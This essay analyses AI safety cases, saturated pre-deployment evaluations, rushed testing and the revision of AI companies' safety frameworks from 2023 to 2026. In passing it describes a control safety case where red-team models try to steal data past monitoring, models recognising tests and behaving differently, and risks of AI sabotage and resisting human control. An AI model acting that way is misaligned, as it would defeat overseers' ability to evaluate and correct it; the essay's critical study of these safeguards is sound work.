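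*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, uses the results of an adversarial test as evidence. In its hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent won't leak secrets. A red team plays the attacker by building models that try to steal data, and the company sees whether its monitoring stops them. A weak red team could make the monitoring look more effective than it is, so the company also has to argue that its attackers were at least as capable as the real model would be. The company could still choose a weak team, which is a good reason to let an outsider pick it.

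Another defence is to record doubts next to the claims they affect. In Hawkins's method, engineers stop after each step of the argument, look for challenges to it and deal with them before continuing. This should work better than a single review at the end, when a doubt about an early step would force the writers to redo everything that depends on that step. It won't remove confirmation bias entirely. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

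Nimrod also shows that recording a doubt is not enough. BAE's reports listed H73 as open, and anyone who read them could have asked about it. The ministry needed a rule that nobody could approve the case while a potentially catastrophic hazard remained open. It also needed someone outside the project to decide when such a hazard was closed, because the team could otherwise relabel it as tolerable, as it did with H73.

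A safety case can also state in advance what would make it invalid. The Military Aviation Authority's manual says that an accepted case is valid only while people follow its procedures for using the system. By that standard, the Nimrod case became invalid as soon as crews used the duct in flight, and the rupture in November 2004 should have reopened it. For an AI model, the conditions could include a higher score on a later test of dangerous abilities, access to new tools, or a reliable way past the safeguards.

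The company should set these conditions before it knows the results, and say what it will do if one is met, such as restricting the model until it has a new safety argument. Someone outside the release team has to watch for them, because a condition that depends on the team reporting its own bad news would be easy to forget.

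## How pre-deployment evaluations of AI models lose their power to warn

AI companies draw much of their evidence that a model is safe enough to release from pre-deployment evaluations. Testers give the model tasks connected with a danger, such as breaking into a simulated network or doing an AI researcher's job. The model passes if it performs below the level that would signal danger. Like a favourable safety case, a pass is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed.

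### What a pass proves

Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous models pass a test. Out of 1,000 models, 855 of the 900 safe ones and 20 of the 100 dangerous ones pass. Since 20 of the 875 models that pass are dangerous, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.3%.

If 90% of the dangerous models pass, they account for 90 of 945 passes. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to 9.5%, so the company learns almost nothing from the test.

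| Chance that a model is dangerous | If 20% of dangerous models pass | If 90% of dangerous models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% |
| After a pass | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| After a fail | 64% | 18% |

If 87.5% of all models pass the good test and 94.5% pass the bad one, a company would struggle to tell from its own results which test it had. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because nobody has a large set of models known to be dangerous to try the tests on. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026).

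### When the tests become too easy

Many evaluations can rule out a danger but can't establish that it exists. A model that fails at simple research tasks can't replace a researcher, but a model that completes them all might still be unable to do the real job. As models improve, nearly all of them reach the top of the scale. The test is then saturated and can no longer rule out the danger for those models.

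In the example, suppose every dangerous model now scores above the danger level, but so do 95% of the safe ones. Failing the evaluation then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.5%. The company can no longer show that the model is safe, but it hasn't learned that the model is dangerous either, so somebody has to decide on other grounds.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed three sets of automated tests of whether the model could automate AI research, then a survey of its own staff. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of these tests were saturated and Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

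The same model also saturated Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz wrote that the formal tests "are no longer good enough to tell us that much". He still thought Anthropic had chosen the right level of safeguards and that every other company had a worse system.

### A survey of 16 employees

Sixteen Anthropic employees answered the survey. The question METR considered crucial was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even if all sixteen had chosen it, the risk could have been large.

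Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had come to doubt the model's abilities on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

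METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The procedure was still lopsided, because employees who had overestimated the model got a chance to correct themselves and the eleven who had given the reassuring answer did not. METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers, because the crucial question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

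METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the company's evidence was not enough to show it. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Months of use provide fairly good evidence, but that evidence is not available before a release.

Surveys may still be worth doing, since people who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that benchmarks miss. METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and allowing answers such as "<1%". It doubts that even these changes would make staff estimates accurate, because its earlier research found that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their own work.

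### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

By the summer of 2026, the argument had largely moved to whether AI was making Anthropic's own research twice as fast. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

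METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's own estimate, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast, which is below two. AI's effect would be just above two if the pace were 2.3 times the old one, which is well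 within METR's range.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the threshold was not crossed, with no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The company reached the same conclusion for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the number. But an early warning should come while people are still unsure, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025 without waiting for certainty. By that standard, it would have been enough that the model had plausibly crossed the threshold.

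Mowshowitz found a similar problem in biology, although he agreed with the decision in that case. Graders estimated that the plans teams produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken them 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for plans produced with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wanted to know what number would have triggered the next threshold. A company that hasn't set that number beforehand can judge any result to be slightly too low.

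### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing (summarised in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but got only days for a newer model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

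To see how much the lost time might matter, suppose that testers have a 10% chance each week of finding a dangerous ability if the model has one. After 26 weeks, only 6.5% of dangerous models would still pass, and a pass would lower the risk that a model is dangerous from the original 10% to less than 1%. After one week, 90% of dangerous models would pass, as in the useless test in the table above.

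The true loss is probably smaller, because testers find the easy problems first and can now automate much of the work. If better tools let them do ten weeks' work in one, 35% of dangerous models would pass, and a pass would lower the risk to about 4%. The newspaper's anonymous sources described one company at one time. Still, several people complained of fewer resources as well as less time, which is hard to explain by better tools alone.

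Outside testers often work quickly too. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release in September 2026. It ran a few tests of its own but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and its knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could judge this evidence independently but could hardly have reproduced the 212 scores in ten days.

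### Old results for a new model

A company can save time by assuming that a new model is much like the previous one. Google DeepMind has turned this assumption into a rule, which it calls a "safety buffer". For each danger, it sets a critical level and a lower alert threshold. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before its next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. It also tests again when it detects a significant jump in ability.

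On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends much more computing power on each question. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 45.1% for the previous Deep Think and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework called for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", but the company published none with the release.

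The Midas Project asked Google why. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google also maintained that its framework did not strictly require these evaluations.

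A week after releasing the updated Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Deep Think had been running on. Until then, people had been using a model that Google had not announced, and the only published evaluation covered its predecessor.

Before this came out, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had defended Google. He argued that anyone could get more out of an existing model by using more computing power on each question, so Deep Think might add little danger. He wanted companies to measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. Brown's point about computing power is good, but it doesn't justify reusing results from a different model.

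The missing evaluation turned out to be reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, in which the model reached no critical level. In cybersecurity, the model crossed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode when Google accounted for its cost.

The old results would still have been out of date. No earlier model could consistently solve three of the tests of whether a model understands its own situation, but the new one solved them almost every time. It stayed below the alert threshold only because it was inconsistent on the other tests. Google dated the results only to February 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether it finished the full evaluation before the 12th.

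Google had been more careful with earlier releases. It published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025), and *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced that safety testers would get the first Gemini 3 Deep Think before subscribers did. Google has since revised its safety framework, and an outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the new text makes it clearer when the company reassesses a new version.

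Reusing earlier work in a safety review is often reasonable, but small differences between models can add up over a long series of comparisons. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for the two models before it, and repeating every detail would not have helped readers. Anthropic judged the biological risk of Opus 5.5 partly by noting that it "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. If ten models in a row are each 5% more capable than the last, the tenth is 63% more capable than the model before the first. NASA's engineers widened the range of acceptable damage to the shuttle in a similar way over successive flights.

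Even a new test can be out of date by the time a model is released. METR (2026) completed its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch. Testing early gives a company more time to act on bad results. But by the time Anthropic published these observations in the system card, METR had finished a much better-informed assessment and referred readers to that one.

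### Reports that come after the release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the report had still not appeared. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research model weeks before publishing the system card.

A late report doesn't mean the tests were late, and Google's reply may have been accurate. But while the card is missing, outsiders can't tell whether a company has finished testing its model. They also lose the chance to point out a weak test before the public starts using the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, gives 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that card came out with the official launch but a week too late for users of Deep Think.

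Cards that appear on time can still contain errors. Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 25 June, 16 days after the launch. It had rated the risk from misalignment "low" in the summary but "very low", the intended rating, in the main text. It had also described a change to the grading of one benchmark that it had not yet made in the runs behind the published scores. As with the surgical checklists, though on a smaller scale, the record described something that had not happened. It is reassuring that Anthropic found the error and published the correction.

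### Where testing has improved

Companies also test for more dangers than they used to. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate evaluations for two levels of biological danger, for the most serious level of cyber ability and for AI that improves itself. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. But OpenAI's grade was only a C+, and more tests don't help much if most are saturated.

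Outsiders are also getting more access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. This was a far more serious examination than ten days with a model. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR, though they no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone.

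In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It is too new to show whether the assessors can publish a finding that OpenAI dislikes.

A company's risk rating can also rise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations. The warning came from tests for something other than misalignment, which suggests that companies should study how a model behaves during a test as well as its score.

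### Who held back releases in 2026

A test can also give a clear warning that nobody acts on. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. The Midas Project reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding.

Several releases in 2026 went differently, though in some cases the restriction came from the government.

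| Model | Restriction | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Extra safeguards on Fable; Mythos only for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Anthropic |
| The same two models, later in June | Restricted on national security grounds | The US government |
| GPT-5.6, late June | Only trusted partners had access until 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request |
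| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Only vetted people and organisations have direct access | Anthropic |
| Astra, 1 September | Stronger safeguards required for release | OpenAI |

In June Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. It judged that people could misuse the model's cyber abilities to cause serious damage, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In Fable, the public version, an older model answers questions on some topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic accepted that the arrangement would block some harmless requests. Anthropic launched Mythos in collaboration with the American government, so it may not have made that choice entirely alone.

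The Commerce Department ordered Fable suspended within days, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's review had cleared this version for general use, so the government either saw a danger the company had missed or wanted a wider margin of safety. The public record doesn't show which. The government later lifted the restrictions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came next. The administration asked for a staggered release because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The limited preview gave time to assess the model's abilities, and the public got access on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).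 The delay of about two weeks shows that a government can slow a release, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's own review, which had not led the company to hold the model back.

Astra is better evidence that a company's tests can still produce an inconvenient result. OpenAI first said the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. After more evaluations, *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating, which required the company to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI assigned it despite the usual pressure to stay below a threshold. But a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is, so OpenAI probably found this result less unwelcome than one that would have stopped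 the release.

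## How AI companies rewrote their safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

A bad test result can hold back a model only if someone has decided what to do about it. AI companies make these decisions in their safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can rewrite when they like. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the policy was in its ninth version by July 2026. Its history is the easiest to follow because Anthropic keeps the old versions online and logs the changes.

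### If this ability, then that safeguard

Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the basic idea behind these policies. Nobody knew when a model would be able to help someone build a biological weapon, but a company could promise not to release such a model without certain safeguards. People who disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive could agree on this rule, since most of the burden would come only when the danger did.

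Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described in detail ASL-2, for the models of the day, and ASL-3, for the next step up, but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the rule would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, that other companies would copy it, and that a model that crossed a threshold would help convince governments of the danger. Anthropic also knew that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

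Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The company might be unable to keep this pause commitment, which required it to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

### Looser details in 2024 and 2025

After the first year, Anthropic checked its own record and admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tasks named in the policy, and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised. It judged that the lapses had created little risk.

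Anthropic responded to three of the four cases by changing or clarifying the rule, and to the fourth, the missing techniques, mainly by changing its practice. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also dropped the fixed margin because nobody knew how to measure it. Both reasons are believable. Admitting that a requirement was missed is also better than recording it as met, as a hospital does when it skips debriefs but ticks the box.

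Version 2.0 also weakened a trigger for stricter safeguards. The first version required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, while version 2.0 required only more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, was dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

Version 2.0 also made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, though this isn't among the eleven notable changes described in the change log. The first version allowed loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. As Williams and Freund point out in a footnote, under version 2.0 it was enough that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government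 to regulate.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It removed the requirement to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal them. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. That may well be right, but the timing gives outsiders reason to wonder whether Anthropic could have met the old requirement.

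### What version 3 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

- **Dropped:** the pause commitment, the list of ever stricter safety levels, and the promise to protect future models from theft by states. The last of these became a recommendation to the whole industry. Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the policy's list of risks.
- **Kept:** the ASL-3 protections already in place, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether the company follows its own procedures.
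- **Added:** Risk Reports, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, outside review in some cases, and a new risk category for sabotage by AI models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps some promises to delay in an appendix, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close to having one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until it matches them.

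Neither situation seems likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead would be unusual. The other situation is ruled out if even one competitor is careless or secretive. If each of five competitors had an 80% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all five could would be only 33%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they could.

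In the appendix, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has that costs about the same, though without necessarily delaying anything.

### A research threshold that kept moving

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more than any other. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic would then have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model would cross the upper threshold if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

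On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed that threshold and the duty attached to it, just as the company was losing confidence that it could avoid the duty. Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so much of the work continued, though it was no longer required.

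The remaining threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The policy's example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of such progress would happen in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

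In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework specified that AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing, because the threshold is meant for runaway acceleration. Suppose that progress used to be ninefold a year, and that human researchers alone would now manage only threefold. If AI tools bring the total back to ninefold, they have doubled the rate, since the researchers alone would need two years to make the same gain. The logic is sound, though a company could reach the point where AI does half of its research without crossing the threshold. The change also took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR later assessed. A company that redefines a threshold so close to using it should report the result under both definitions.

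METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, which was close to the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it in July. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November that this model did not meet the threshold, but told investors the next day, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

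Both statements can be true. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and the filing relied on future models and the overall rate of progress. But the filing didn't name the models or quantify the acceleration. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under the old policy, this threshold would have required security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build in time without pausing, potentially for years. The new policy sets substantive tasks, none of which requires a pause. The company has to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, test its models' goals, improve its own attacks on its safeguards, and report on all of it.

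### Who checks the Risk Reports

Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a Risk Report covers all the models that Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. A new one appears every three to six months. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If its reason for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

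The Risk Report closes a gap in the old framework, which barely addressed how the separate dangers and safeguards added up. But the company can also admit in the report that the risk is high and go ahead anyway, so the report records the decision well but does little to restrain it.

Anthropic must submit a report to outside review only if it covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. The reviewers then see a nearly complete text, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have 30 days to write a public assessment. METR reviewed the research sections of the February and August reports, although Anthropic was not required to allow it, and criticised the evidence in the February report.

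The November filing will test the compulsory version. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic says that it has met the threshold but that its newest model has not, so on a strict reading it could claim that no model yet qualifies. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand a review anyway. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and urged the trust to demand one next time.

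Anthropic calls the goals in its Roadmap "ambitious but achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. One goal was for the company to become better at finding ways around its own biological weapons filters than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original wording, the deadline of 1 January 2027 and the completion date of 6 October 2026. The company judged its own success, but it had at least set the goal and the comparison eight months earlier.

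### What a careless competitor changes elsewhere

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models from Low to Critical in four areas. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version reduced the scale to High and Critical and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger. It also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

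Google DeepMind made a similar move a year before Anthropic. In its first framework, of May 2024, it said it would pause work or take other precautions if a model came close to a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Later that year it widened the framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

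Meta's framework, also from February 2025, appears stricter because Meta promises not to release a model it rates as high risk and to stop developing one it rates as critical. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this means Meta's model is no longer critical once a competitor releases an equally dangerous one.

All four companies thus have a way to do less if a competitor does less. If one company uses its exception, the others can cite that as evidence that safeguards are not standard and use their own. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards has the opposite effect, but only if another company adopts them first.

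### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that the danger comes from the whole industry. The company says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

A pause by Anthropic would lower total risk only if its own models add more risk than other developers would add if Anthropic fell behind. Nobody can measure either amount well, and the company has a strong commercial interest in believing that the second is large. A pause might also make the second amount smaller, or even reduce the risk from other developers, since governments would find it hard to ignore a leading company that stopped its own work. Williams and Freund write that a pause could have "galvanized action".

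The other argument is that the old rules distorted judgement, because admitting that a model was dangerous would have been ruinous. The November filing supports this only weakly. Anthropic did declare that it had met a threshold once the consequences were bearable, but METR had said publicly five days earlier that the company might already have crossed it, and a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. If the consequences of a finding bias the people who make it, another remedy is to give the decision to someone else.

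Critics reply that a commitment was never real if a company drops it when it starts to bind. The dates partly support them. When Anthropic removed the pause commitment, its leaders already saw a reasonable chance of crossing the threshold within two years, and the company declared the threshold met eight and a half months later. Anthropic can answer that the policy did bind once, because it built and activated the ASL-3 protections to comply. The evidence suggests that the old policy could make Anthropic spend a lot of money and effort, but that nobody should have relied on it to make the company pause.

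Anthropic's old policy had included an exception based on competitors' actions, in some form, from the start. Yet in the introduction to version 3.4, Anthropic says that the policy had promised safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and say why. They preferred the last because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, so they saw dropping the commitment as a smaller loss than others did. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially those on models that the public never sees, and noted that Anthropic had not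 lowered any protection already in place.

They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, that it could have promised minimum staffing for safety work, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also thought a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic has since changed its position on that last point. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities. At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. After training a model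 that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

A company without a pause commitment has therefore paused some of its work. This counts against the view that the rewrite was only an excuse to go faster. It also makes the argument against one company pausing on its own look too broad, because Amodei evidently thinks such a delay can be worthwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", so he seems to accept delays of weeks but not of years.

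But these delays are management decisions. Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time, and on 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4, written in July, as its current policy. Its executives can therefore speed up again without amending the policy.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The median score was 18%. A typical company could nearly triple its score by copying others, since a framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 51%, but no company had the practices needed to earn the remaining 49%.

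The study also found that companies had weakened some commitments without explaining why. That finding is more useful than the total scores, which depend on how the researchers chose and weighted the criteria. The scores also don't measure whether a company would keep its word. A company earns credit for a firm promise to pause even if nobody there intends to honour it, and loses points if it honestly withdraws the promise. The scores predate version 3.0, so they don't assess whether the Risk Reports make up for what that version dropped.

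The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute gathers evidence about each company, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades by area, such as OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment. The experts can give credit for things no checklist anticipated, but a letter grade reveals little of their reasoning. A C+ could mean they all found a company mediocre, or that one would have given it an A− and another a D. Although the panel does the grading, the institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, which is a reason to read the evidence behind the grades.

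### What the change logs reveal

For each change, an outsider can ask what risk the old rule addressed and what addresses it now. Anthropic's stated reasons make these questions much easier to answer.

| Change | Reason given | What guards against the danger now | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests instead of three, 2024 | Short deadlines led to rushed tests | Extra tests after a large increase in effective computing power | Simplification |
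| No ASL-3 protection against sophisticated insiders, 2025 | Theft by staff adds little to this danger | Nothing in that standard | Unclear, and badly timed |
| No pause commitment, February 2026 | One company's pause may not lower the overall risk | Two narrow promises to delay, and public reports | Decay in the rule, openly defended |
| No radiological or nuclear risks, February 2026 | None | Nothing in the policy | Impossible to judge |
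| Trust can demand outside review, April 2026 | None needed | A new safeguard | Stronger on paper, unused by August |
| Complete Risk Reports for at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance, July 2026 | Some details are too sensitive for a growing company | A lightly redacted version for the others | Probably harmless |

The two unexplained changes show why reasons matter. Readers need an explanation when a company removes a risk from its framework, though not when it adds a safeguard, because the removal might reflect careful research or an oversight. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thought radiological and nuclear risks likely to be catastrophic, but only the company can confirm whether they are right.

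Logs also have gaps, and Zhu found across seven developers that these tend to occur where a rule got weaker. Anthropic offers a marked-up comparison with the previous text for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest revisions. A marked-up comparison of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a table of old promises and their replacements would be readable. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explained its reasons at length without using the word "pause". Readers had to go to Karnofsky's separate post to learn that he considered the move away from the pause commitment the biggest change.

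Anthropic is candid in the log's best entries. In the July 2026 entry, it admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and explains which case the new wording excludes. It also included a section in its August Risk Report on policy changes since the previous report, so readers could see the new rule next to the result.

Stating a reason for a change also lets outsiders check it later. If three months was too short for good tests, the tests should have improved once staff had six. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it will try not to make a Roadmap goal easier "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. The company archives its old goals with their deadlines, so anyone can check whether it made one easier shortly before it was due.

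## What keeps a review working: outside checks, retraining and pruning

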